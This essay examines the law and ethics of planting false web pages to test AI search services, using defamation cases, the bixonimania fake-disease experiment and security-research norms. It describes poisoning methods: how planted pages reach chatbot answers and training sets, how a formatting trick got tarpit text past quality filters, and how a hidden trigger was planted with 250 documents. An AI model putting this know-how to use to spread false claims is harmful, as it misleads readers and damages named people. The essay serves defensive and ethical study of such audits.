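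Invented people have no reputation to lose, and their names can serve as markers. But it is hard to make sure that no real person has the same name. Guerra and colleagues checked their names against real people and organisations, but a web search finds only people who are on the web. Suppose one American in 500 has a certain first name and one in 1,000 has a certain surname. If the two are independent, about 680 of the country's 340 million people have both. Many of them will have almost no web presence, and a planted page could hurt these people most because it might be the first result for their name.

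Giving a fictional person a job and a town makes an accidental match with a real person less likely, but more damaging if it happens. Germain's second page described an Officer Maria Rodriguez of the Miami police, and there may well be a real officer with that name. An auditor can reduce the risk by using an unusual name and an invented town or employer.

The best-known case about a fictional character sharing a real person's name was decided in England. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle* published a humorous article about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. A barrister of the same name sued, and acquaintances testified that they had thought the article was about him. The newspaper said it had made the character up, but the House of Lords upheld the barrister's award of £1,750 in December 1909.

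Dead people have a real web presence and can't suffer from a false claim themselves. In England and the United States, relatives generally can't sue for defamation of the dead, though German law protects a dead person's memory, and disparaging it can be a crime. Relatives may still be hurt, especially soon after a death, and a claim that a company's late founder stole his recipes also reflects on the people who run it now. Results from tests on dead people may also not apply to living people, because much of the web's information about historical figures comes from encyclopedias and books, and an AI search company's precautions for living people wouldn't cover them.

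People who have not agreed to take part would make the most representative sample, because the auditor could pick names at random and include those who would have refused. However, the auditor knows too little about them to judge what would hurt them, and they may not find out about the claim in time to object. The auditor can answer part of the same question with an imitation search tool, without showing the claim to the public, but would still send a false statement about a real person to the company that runs the model.

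### How the law applies to a planted page

Defamation law protects people and companies against false statements that damage their reputation. The rules vary by country and by American state. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court ruling, lists five elements of defamation in that state: the statement is defamatory, someone other than the plaintiff received it, it refers to the plaintiff, the recipient understood that it was defamatory, and it caused injury. For some kinds of serious accusation, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a specific financial loss.

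A claim that someone ate 7.5 hot dogs would almost certainly fail the first test, but a claim that a scientist invented her data would easily pass it.

Under American law, liability also depends on what the publisher knew. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. These rules protect publishers who make honest mistakes, but do little for auditors, who know their claims are false. In England, claimants don't have to prove fault, and the publisher has to prove that a defamatory statement is true. But since 2013, claimants have had to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation.

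According to Adams, a plaintiff in Delaware doesn't have to prove that a reader believed the statement, so an auditor can't rely solely on the argument that nobody would believe the page. An obvious joke may still be safe because reasonable readers wouldn't take it as a statement of fact, but it makes a poor test of AI search. If Germain's page had accused a real person of something shameful, his added line, "this is not satire", would have weakened his legal defence.

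Consent is a defence to defamation in both American and English law, but it covers only what the person agreed to. Someone who agrees to a page falsely saying they came last in a contest has not agreed to one saying they were disqualified for cheating. Written consent to the exact text therefore protects both the researcher and the person named.

The author of a defamatory statement can also be responsible when other people repeat it, if the author intended the repetition or should have expected it. In *Slipper v BBC* (1991), the English Court of Appeal let a retired detective argue that the BBC was responsible for newspaper reviews that repeated a film's unflattering portrayal of him. An auditor would struggle to argue that repetition by an AI service was unforeseeable, because the page was made to test for it. It is less clear who is responsible for what the model adds. If the page says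 that an economist came last in a contest and the answer says she cheated, the auditor has a better argument that the company is responsible for the accusation.

A note on the page saying that its contents are invented can protect the auditor against a legal claim based on the page, because courts normally read a publication as a whole. The note helps much less against a claim based on an AI answer that omits it. Putting the note in the same sentence as the false statement makes it harder for the AI service to separate the two, but may also change the test's result.

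### What courts have said about AI answers

In all the main court cases about AI statements, the plaintiffs allege that the AI system made the statements up. How the courts treated disclaimers and warnings is still useful to auditors.

The radio host Mark Walters brought what was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely said the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to OpenAI's disclaimers and the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the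 output. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says the judge also accepted its arguments that Walters could not prove even negligence and could not recover damages.

Walters had objected that disclaimers shouldn't excuse repeating falsehoods. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes his description of OpenAI as "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on stories while admitting they may not be true. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the suit was too weak to resolve much. But in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he wrote that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such suits.

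In 2026, two American judges declined to treat the Walters ruling as grounds for dismissing cases against Google. One case concerns James Keene, an author who once worked undercover in prison to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. He says that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't say this. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Thomas Durkin's ruling of 14 September. Durkin noted that the journalist in the Walters case had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen several warnings, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google expects facts. He also found that linking to a correct source doesn't make up for a false statement, because many users have no reason to check the source. He did not decide whether Google had shown a disclaimer.

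Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint alleges that Google kept publishing false statements about him until late September 2026, although he had first complained in May 2025.

In the other case, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July, Adams let the whole suit proceed. Starbuck had sent Google's legal department two notices before the statements appeared, and she reasoned that ignoring them could be evidence of actual malice. The ruling doesn't decide whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can. Starbuck had dropped an earlier suit against Meta over its chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation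 Suit* (2026).

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the clearest evidence of lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers blamed Google results saying it had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and its complaint mentions one customer who withdrew from a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive said the claims were false. A letter accompanying the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

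The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to have evidence of financial losses and does not appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

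On 28 May 2026, a German court granted an interim injunction after AI Overviews falsely linked publishers to subscription scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content and held the company directly liable for them (LG München I, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers this theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood itself.

### If the auditor wrote the source

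The Munich court gave three reasons for denying Google the protection it has for ordinary search results, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court said that AI Overviews use their own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. If an auditor planted the false claim on a web page, the first reason would still apply, but the second would be weaker because the claim would have a source, and the third would be weaker because the victim could sue the auditor.

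American law generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide. If an AI answer closely follows a planted page, the company could argue that the auditor provided the information, while the person named could argue that the company wrote a new statement. The cases against Google are unlikely to settle this, because the plaintiffs say no real source contained the claims.

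An auditor who publishes a damaging claim on a website, knowing it to be false, can face an ordinary defamation suit whether or not an AI service repeats it. If a service does repeat it, the damages may increase because the claim spreads further. The person named might also find the auditor easier to sue than Google, because it is simpler to prove what an author knew than what the responsible employees of a large company knew.

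The notices in the Keene and Starbuck cases also suggest that an auditor should take down a planted page at once if a person named on it complains, even if this ruins the experiment. The services that repeated the error may continue to do so after the page is deleted, so the auditor should also report the error to them.

### Accuracy under European data protection law

Harmless falsehoods are mostly not defamatory, but they may still breach European data protection law. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and those responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. The rule applies whether or not an error harms someone's reputation, so a false hot-dog record also counts as inaccurate data.

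A complaint about ChatGPT tests how this applies to AI answers. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine.

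In its complaint, noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had since gained web search, which might make the story less likely to reappear. One of its lawyers, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, argued that "a tiny disclaimer" about mistakes was not enough. The Irish authority later took over as lead regulator, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

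An auditor covered by the GDPR who plants a false claim about an identifiable living person probably becomes responsible for its accuracy. The regulation doesn't apply to the dead or to people who don't exist, although a page about an invented person may turn out to identify a real person. If the auditor's legal basis for using a volunteer's data is consent, the volunteer can withdraw that consent at any time.

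The exemptions differ for journalism and research. Article 85 requires EU countries to make exceptions for journalism and academic expression where these are necessary to protect free speech. The exceptions can cover the accuracy principle, but their extent depends on national law. Article 89, which covers scientific research, lets countries limit some individual rights, including the right to correction, but it doesn't remove the accuracy principle. A university team therefore shouldn't assume that describing its audit as research exempts it from that principle.

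Britain's version of the journalism exemption can release a publisher from the accuracy rule if it reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest and that following the rule would be incompatible with its journalistic purpose. A reporter could argue that a planted page is a step towards an article about AI search, but a regulator could answer that the article didn't need a false claim about someone who hadn't agreed to it. The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so an auditor there may face no accuracy rule for a harmless claim.

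### Trivial claims without consent

An auditor could pick 50 local councillors at random and plant a page about each, saying that the councillor keeps a tortoise. Almost nobody would think less of a councillor for this. The auditor could remove the pages after three weeks, and the results would show how AI services handle claims about minor public figures, without the bias of a volunteer sample. Social scientists already send employers applications from invented people, and the wasted time probably harms each manager more than the false claim would harm a councillor. Without such tests, the public may learn how services treat real people mainly from cases like Wolf River's, after the harm has happened.

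This is a serious argument, but the comparison with employers doesn't hold. Asking employers for consent would spoil a résumé study because they are the ones being tested. Here the test is of ChatGPT, which will read the page the same way whether or not the councillor has agreed to it, as long as nobody announces the test online. If the claim really is trivial, many councillors should be willing to agree.

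Asking also reveals problems that the auditor couldn't have predicted. For example, the tortoise claim would make a councillor who campaigns against keeping exotic pets look like a hypocrite. If one councillor in 50 has a reason like this to mind, and the reasons are independent, a random sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor also can't promise that an AI service will repeat the tortoise claim without adding something worse, since ChatGPT's story about Holmen combined correct details of his life with an invented murder.

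Some people, such as heads of government, will probably never agree to have false statements published about them. In their case, an auditor can use an imitation search tool or study falsehoods that other people have already spread. Neither method tests whether a live service would find a new false page about someone who refused, but an auditor can estimate this from tests on volunteers with a similar web presence. The remaining uncertainty is a weak reason to publish a falsehood about someone without asking them.

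## Harm to readers and to the public record

A planted page that names no real person can still mislead its readers, and its claim can remain in scientific papers, archives and training data after the test ends. The best-documented case is bixonimania, an eye condition that a Swedish researcher invented in 2024 and a medical journal later described as real.

### The invention of bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how language models work. Few of them knew where the training data came from, she recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She decided to invent a disease and trace how it spread from a few web mentions into chatbots' answers.

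According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, a research team started in early 2024 and published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server where scientists post studies that other experts haven't reviewed yet. The papers described the invented disease as a pink discoloration of the eyelids and linked it to blue light.

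The team filled the papers with jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". In the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), the invented authors thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation pays for "its work in advanced trickery". They report that their program detects the condition with 92 percent accuracy, then say that "this entire paper is made up". They also give the wavelengths of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

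But the abstract contains no jokes or warnings. It describes a disorder that affects about 1 in 90,000 people. Search results and literature databases often show only the abstract, so a person or a program could easily come across the claim without any sign that it was false.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Smithsonian magazine, which takes these answers from a report in Nature, adds that some questions named the condition and others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

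The claim then reached a journal. On 27 November 2024, Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In a passage about screen time, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and says that research on its mechanism is under way. The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the authors disagree.

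Nature reported on the experiment on 7 April 2026. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), which had been online for 23 months. The first paper is no longer on the server either.

### What the answers prove

The conversations in which Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms are her best evidence. When she mentioned pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She said she had no pain, spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was thinking about blue-light glasses. The chatbot went through other pigmentation disorders and eventually suggested bixonimania. No model would produce that word by chance, so the claim that planted material can reach a chatbot's answers is secure.

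Osmanovic Thunström's conversations don't show how often an ordinary patient would have heard the word. She knew which details led to it, and each of her replies brought the conversation closer to the text of the papers. In her account to Scientific American, she doesn't say how many conversations she had or how many ended without the word.

The answers to direct questions are weaker evidence. A model that accepts the premise of a question could call almost any obscure disease intriguing and rare. Gemini's remark about blue light is more specific, so it is better evidence unless the question mentioned blue light. The team could have checked for guesswork by also asking about an invented condition that it had never published.

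The first of the papers, which were full of Star Trek jokes, appeared on 26 April 2024. Any chatbot answer from before then must have come from the blog posts or from guesswork, although in the popular version of the story the papers fooled the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots did pick up the papers as well, which surprised her, and those later answers are a fairer test of whether the jokes made any difference. From November 2024, however, a chatbot could also rely on the Cureus article, which is peer-reviewed and contains no jokes. She thinks the article made the models treat the condition as more real, which would mean that a side effect of the experiment had changed its later results.

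She had set out to show how training data shapes a model, and she pointed to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive of the web many developers train on. The April answers aren't evidence of this, because anything the chatbots took from pages a few weeks old must have come through search. An answer from 2025 could have come from either training data or search.

### A mild condition, left online for two years

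The team's conduct has much in its favor. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, so the question mattered. Pink eyelids are not a frightening diagnosis. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to reduce the risk of harm, and she did little to publicize the diagnosis beyond the posts and papers. Anyone who read a whole paper would have noticed that it was a joke.

The papers still posed an avoidable risk to readers. The first paper claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients lose their symptoms after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. Someone with an eye infection who believed this might buy glasses and delay treatment. The team could have left out both statements without weakening the test.

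The invented disease's real symptoms also made it easier to come across by accident. People with sore eyes describe them to chatbots, but they are unlikely to search for a hot-dog championship they have never heard of. An auditor who invents a disease therefore exposes more bystanders, meaning people outside the study who may meet the planted content, than one who invents a contest.

Banchhor and colleagues are less innocent bystanders. They seem to have cited a paper without reading it, and the journal also objected to two of their other references. But their 250 patients gave time and blood for a study that the journal has now retracted. If the references had been careless only in ordinary ways, the journal might have issued a correction instead.

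The length of the experiment is the hardest part to defend. By the end of April 2024, the team had shown that chatbots would repeat the claim. Leaving the papers up after that mainly tested whether scientists would cite them, which was a different experiment on different people and needed its own justification. The team could have asked Preprints.org to withdraw the papers at any time, since its advice on *withdrawing your preprint* lists data fabrication as a ground for withdrawal. The server can also act much faster than it did here. It withdrew *Synthetic mRNA Vaccines and Transcriptomic Dysregulation* (2025) seven weeks after posting it.

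Most of the commentary has been about failings other than the researchers' own. Experts quoted by Smithsonian magazine blame weak filters, careless scientists and trusting users, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* is about why people trust the wrong sources. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry for the chatbots' answers, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*. Anyone who uses such entries to count how often chatbots cause harm will include an event that researchers arranged.

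### The comparison with deliberate infection

In a medical challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues see the same structure in research that exposes people to bots or misinformation, which they call a social challenge study. They consider how a dozen standards from medical challenge trials would apply online. The five that matter most for a planted page are scientific need, the lack of an alternative, the lowest effective dose, protection of third parties and independent review.

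Medical trials and planted pages put different people at risk, which is an important limit on the comparison. Volunteers in a medical trial agree to take part, and doctors screen them, watch them and isolate them while they are infectious. When an auditor plants a page, the AI service takes the volunteer's place, and the only people exposed are third parties. Exposure of third parties, which doctors can mostly contain, is therefore the main risk of a planted page. Sen and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that online exposure is more diffuse and less predictable than exposure in a clinic.

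Scientific need means that the study fills a real gap in knowledge and has a clear hypothesis. The bixonimania experiment probably met this requirement in early 2024. A similar page published today just to show that a chatbot can repeat a falsehood would not meet it, because Germain, Osmanovic Thunström and the data-void study have all shown this already. A study could still meet it by comparing established websites with new ones, if it used enough pages to detect a difference.

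Sen and colleagues admit that online researchers nearly always have alternative methods. They therefore ask whether another method would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism, and they want researchers to record which methods they considered and why those were inadequate. In the bixonimania experiment, pasting the papers into a chatbot would have been enough to test whether the model would detect the jokes. The papers had to be online only to test whether a search would find them.

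Doctors use the smallest dose of a pathogen that will give a result. For Sen and colleagues, the equivalent of dose is how often, how intensely and for how long people meet the harmful content. An auditor can estimate it roughly by multiplying the number of pages by the days they stay up. The data-void study had 56 pages online for at least 25 days, or at least 1,400 page-days. If Preprints.org withdrew both bixonimania papers on the same day, those two papers also total about 1,400. The comparison is crude, because a page on a scientific server may get far more readers than one on a new website, but it shows that planting only two pages can do little to limit exposure if they have no removal date.

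A page's believability is also part of the dose. Guerra and colleagues gave most of their pages five features that are supposed to attract AI citations: correct technical terms, an early summary, citations in the text, statistics and safety guidance. All five probably also make a false page more convincing to people. Since they made no detectable difference to uptake, the principle of the lowest dose is a reason to leave them out unless the auditor is studying them.

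To protect third parties, Sen and colleagues recommend monitoring and debriefing, and they warn that people may pass a false claim on by word of mouth. They also describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan on the harm done by research itself, in which a survey with 18 questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 percent. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered another explanation next to each theory. The effect is small, and surveys differ from web pages, but the result suggests that auditors who correct a false claim should also tell readers what is true.

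Independent review can be hard to arrange. Many ethics committees know little about online systems, and Sen and colleagues say that review of some security research can be overcautious or not critical enough. Journalists usually have no committee. An auditor can still find someone outside the team who understands the subject and agree beforehand that this person can stop the test. Osmanovic Thunström got advice from physicians and patients, which is useful but a weaker safeguard because a team can ignore it.

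Sen and colleagues also suggest asking a platform or its moderators for permission when researchers can't ask the individuals. Telling Preprints.org about the plan would not have revealed it to any chatbot. The server would probably have refused, and the team would then have had to use its own website, where the papers would have looked less scientific. That would have weakened a test of whether chatbots rely on scientific-looking sources. But other scientists depend on the server, and the team had no right to decide for them that a stronger test justified posting the papers there without permission.

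### Safeguards and their cost to the test

Auditors who publish false pages can protect bystanders in several ways, but each safeguard leaves some people unprotected, and some safeguards change what the test measures.

| Safeguard | Whom it misses | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial subject | Almost nobody | Services may handle health or money more strictly |
| Warning in the text | People whose AI answer leaves it out | Large, because the model can read the warning |
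| Warning in an image | Users of AI answers and of screen readers | Small, unless the service reads images |
| Check that names are unused | Namesakes with no web presence | None |
| No links or promotion | People who find the page by searching | The page may never enter an index |
| Blocking training crawlers | Users of services that ignore the block | None for search |
| Removal at the end | People who saw the claim earlier or meet a copy | Nobody can repeat the test |

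Planting claims about a trivial subject protects people best, because it works even when every other safeguard fails. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who followed code from ChatGPT Search in November 2024. The code led him to a fake website, where he gave away the private key to his cryptocurrency, and thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. Some AI services keep answering from an old copy of a page for a day or more, so no correction could have reached him in time. Auditors should avoid inventing claims about subjects that people act on immediately, such as medicines, payments and software.

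Luo and colleagues also show that researchers can study such subjects without inventing a danger for the main test. They asked seven AI search services about 100 malicious websites from public threat lists. They rated 47 percent of the answers as risky, and 34 percent cited the harmful content directly.

One safeguard in the table is a warning saved as an image. The auditor puts a picture of the words "This page is fictional and part of a study" in large letters at the top of the page, so that people who open the page see the warning but a fetcher that collects only text does not pick it up. The auditor must also leave the warning out of the image's text description, because the fetcher could collect it from there. Blind people who use software to read the page aloud depend on that description, so they would hear the false claim with no warning. A spoken recording that starts when someone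 presses a clearly named button might help, but the button's name could also reveal the test.

Putting the warning in an image also makes the result harder to interpret. If the auditor complains that a chatbot accepted a claim a careful reader would have rejected, the company can answer that the reader had a warning the model didn't have. The auditor can still claim that the service relied on a single unsupported page. Some services may also read text inside images, so it is worth first testing whether each one can report a code shown in a picture on a harmless page.

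Osmanovic Thunström stated in the text of her papers that the content was false, which made the test fairer and the models' failure more informative. But it also meant that she was testing whether a chatbot would detect an admission that a real fraudster would not make. A chatbot could pass her test and still repeat a well-written lie. For a health claim, it would have been better to put the admission in the abstract, which would have protected more people, even though it would have made the test easier to pass.

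Leaving out links and promotion is easy but can ruin a test. None of the 15 data-void pages that the team left for search engines to find appeared in an answer. Submitting the page to a search engine avoids this problem without exposing social media users to the claim.

Auditors should routinely block training crawlers. A site's robots.txt file can disallow Common Crawl's CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot while allowing the crawlers that build search indexes, though this works only if the crawlers comply with the file. The block is easiest to set up on the auditor's own website, which is another reason not to use somebody else's server.

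### Why deleted pages survive

Preprint servers deliberately keep a record of what they withdraw. bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, keeps a withdrawn article in its history, and other services learn of the withdrawal through ordinary indexing and crawling, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). The correction therefore reaches those services in the same way as the original claim, and no faster. Preprints.org removes the text of some withdrawn articles but permanently keeps the title, the authors' names and a notice. It also tells indexing organisations about the withdrawal.

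A withdrawal notice can be a poor correction. The notice for the second bixonimania paper says that the content was fabricated but doesn't say that the disease is fictitious, and it appears under a title that still links blue light to the condition. A reader could conclude that somebody had faked a study of a real disease. The Cureus notice mentions a fictitious disease without naming it, so a search for "bixonimania" may not find it. Copies of the article saved before the retraction still contain the false sentence, without any warning.

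The notice for the second paper also still displays an open licence, which lets anyone distribute and reuse the work if they credit it. Copies are therefore legal, and withdrawing a paper from one server doesn't stop another from hosting it. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) describes a paper that Preprints.org took down because ChatGPT had invented some of its references. That August, the author posted a revised version on another server, Research Square, whose alert for retracted work wasn't working. According to one specialist, most of the references were still fictitious, and many made millipedes look like worse crop pests than they are.

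Training collections are harder to correct because developers keep copies of them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether deliberately corrupted pages get into these collections. They tracked the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Two are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, serves text and code that look normal but contain errors.

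Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three addresses where people ran tarpits, which generate endless pages to attract crawlers. One tarpit page from early 2025 also got into FineWeb, a public collection of training text. Because tarpits are designed to attract crawlers and never run out of pages, the 564 documents provide little evidence about how likely Common Crawl is to store an ordinary planted page. However, they show that the archive has no reliable way to keep false pages out.

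The filters that developers apply afterwards may not help much. Zhang and colleagues found defects, such as invented facts and broken logic, in 66.5 percent of Poison Fountain's code samples. But 93.6 percent of its output passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95 percent of real code. For the tarpit text, adding a full stop to the end of every paragraph raised the share that passed from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. The filters test the form of a text and don't check whether it is true, so a planted page in tidy prose would probably pass.

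A page in a training collection won't necessarily change a model. In research that Zhang and colleagues cite, planting a hidden trigger took 250 poisoned documents, and an auditor's page is one document. The risk is higher for an invented word, because no accurate page about the word exists. The risk also grows with every article that repeats the claim.

Guerra and colleagues took their pages down, but they released their code and their collection of data voids in a public repository so that others could check the work. This is good scientific practice, but it puts the invented claims back on the web. Sharing the material in a password-protected file, with the password in the accompanying note, would keep most crawlers out while still giving researchers access.

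### A cleanup plan

An auditor can't remove every copy of a planted claim, so the practical aim is to make the truth easier to find than the claim. Most of this work is simple if the auditor plans it before publishing anything.

1. Set an end date and name the person responsible for it. That person keeps a list of every address, marker and question. The plan should also say what will end the test early, such as a complaint, or a server log that shows more human visitors than the team expected.

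2. On the end date, put a correction at the same address. Deleting the page would recreate the data void and leave old copies as the only sources. The correction should be ordinary text, and the page's title should change with it, because search results display the title. AI services often extract single passages, so every sentence that names the invention should also deny it. For example: "Bixonimania is not a real disease; researchers invented it in 2024 to test chatbots." The page should then tell people with sore eyes where to find real advice.

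3. Ask search engines to visit the corrected page, and write to anyone who has hosted, cited or copied the old one. If an AI service still repeats the claim, report the answer to the company.

4. Ask the original questions again after a day, a week, a month and six months. Silence in a few answers proves little. When a company releases a new model, ask it with search switched off, since the claim may have entered its training data.

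5. Set up an alert for the invented word and keep it running for at least two years. An alert would have shown the Cureus article soon after it came out, and a letter to the editor could have had the sentence corrected more than a year before the retraction.

6. Keep paying for the domain. If it expires, a stranger can buy it and publish anything at an address that citations and stored copies still point to. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about $60 would once have bought enough expired domains to corrupt 0.01 percent of a large collection of training images.

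## What the norms of security research require

Security researchers also test companies' products without asking, and they have argued for years about what they owe those products' other users. Their main statement of principles is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which a working group led by David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department has since archived the report, but the leading security conferences still refer authors to it. *The Menlo Report* takes three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis of American rules for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth.

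- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. Researchers also respect people who aren't the targets of a study but are affected by it. For a planted page, these are its readers.
- Beneficence: researchers avoid harm, assess risks and benefits systematically, and try to improve the balance between them.
- Justice: researchers share out the burdens and benefits of a study fairly. Planted pages do best where little else exists, so an audit may fall hardest on people who ask about rare illnesses or search in a language with few websites.
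- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they did.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who tells everyone about a planted page in advance respects its readers but ruins the test.

### How conferences apply the principles

Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, which can reject a paper on ethical grounds. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They found that the rules differ between conferences and change from year to year. USENIX Security, one of the four, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025 and rejected over 20 percent of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked one.

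For its 2026 conference, USENIX told authors to list everyone their work might affect, the possible harms, what they did to reduce those harms, and why they went ahead. Its guidelines say that approval from a review board (the committee that oversees a university's research on people) is not enough, and neither is copying a procedure from an earlier study. An auditor therefore can't justify a planted page by pointing out that Germain or the data-void team planted one first. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then explain how other researchers might avoid it.

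For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics section optional, though it strongly encourages one and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another of the four, is stricter. It requires all authors to complete an ethics field that year, even if they only write "None", and a research ethics committee checks the papers that reviewers flag. Authors who test other people's live systems have to discuss possible harms, including "upsetting or confusing owners, operators, or users". This rule covers bystanders, because someone who gets a planted claim from ChatGPT is a confused user.

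Conference reviewers see a paper only after the experiment, when the false pages may have been online for months. Journalists and companies can publish their results without any conference review. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed also warned that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write the ethics section instead of thinking about the problem.

### The Linux kernel experiment

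The conferences tightened their rules partly because of an experiment on Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to the kernel, the core program of Linux, and developers called maintainers review the patches and decide which to accept.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws past the Linux kernel's maintainers. They wrote small patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", that appeared to fix a minor problem but also introduced a hidden bug. They sent the patches under false identities, as the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board noted in a report quoted by Machek (2021).

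IEEE S&P (2021) counts five patches from two anonymous accounts. Three contained bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because they noticed the bugs. They did accept one patch that was a valid fix. The researchers sent the fifth, which was unrelated to the study, from one of the accounts by accident. The researchers' own statement, quoted by the kernel developer Kees Cook (2021), counts four patches, apparently leaving out the accidental one.

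The 2021 symposium accepted the paper, whose review scores were in the top 5 percent. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical problem, but nobody pursued it. In November 2020 the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and a group of security professionals and academics objected in a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study seemed to have experimented on developers. The symposium's chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's review board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper. They later said that asking so late was a mistake, because a board should decide before an experiment starts. The board's documents also turned out to have too little detail about what the researchers had done.

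The dispute grew much bigger in April 2021, when the same group sent patches from another project. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, this project was meant to find bugs that other patches had introduced. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, asked developers to stop accepting patches from the university and to review all its earlier ones. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reported that the advisory board soon said the new patches appeared to have been sent in good faith. The board and the Linux Foundation still asked the researchers to disclose every buggy patch from the 2020 experiment and withdraw the paper.

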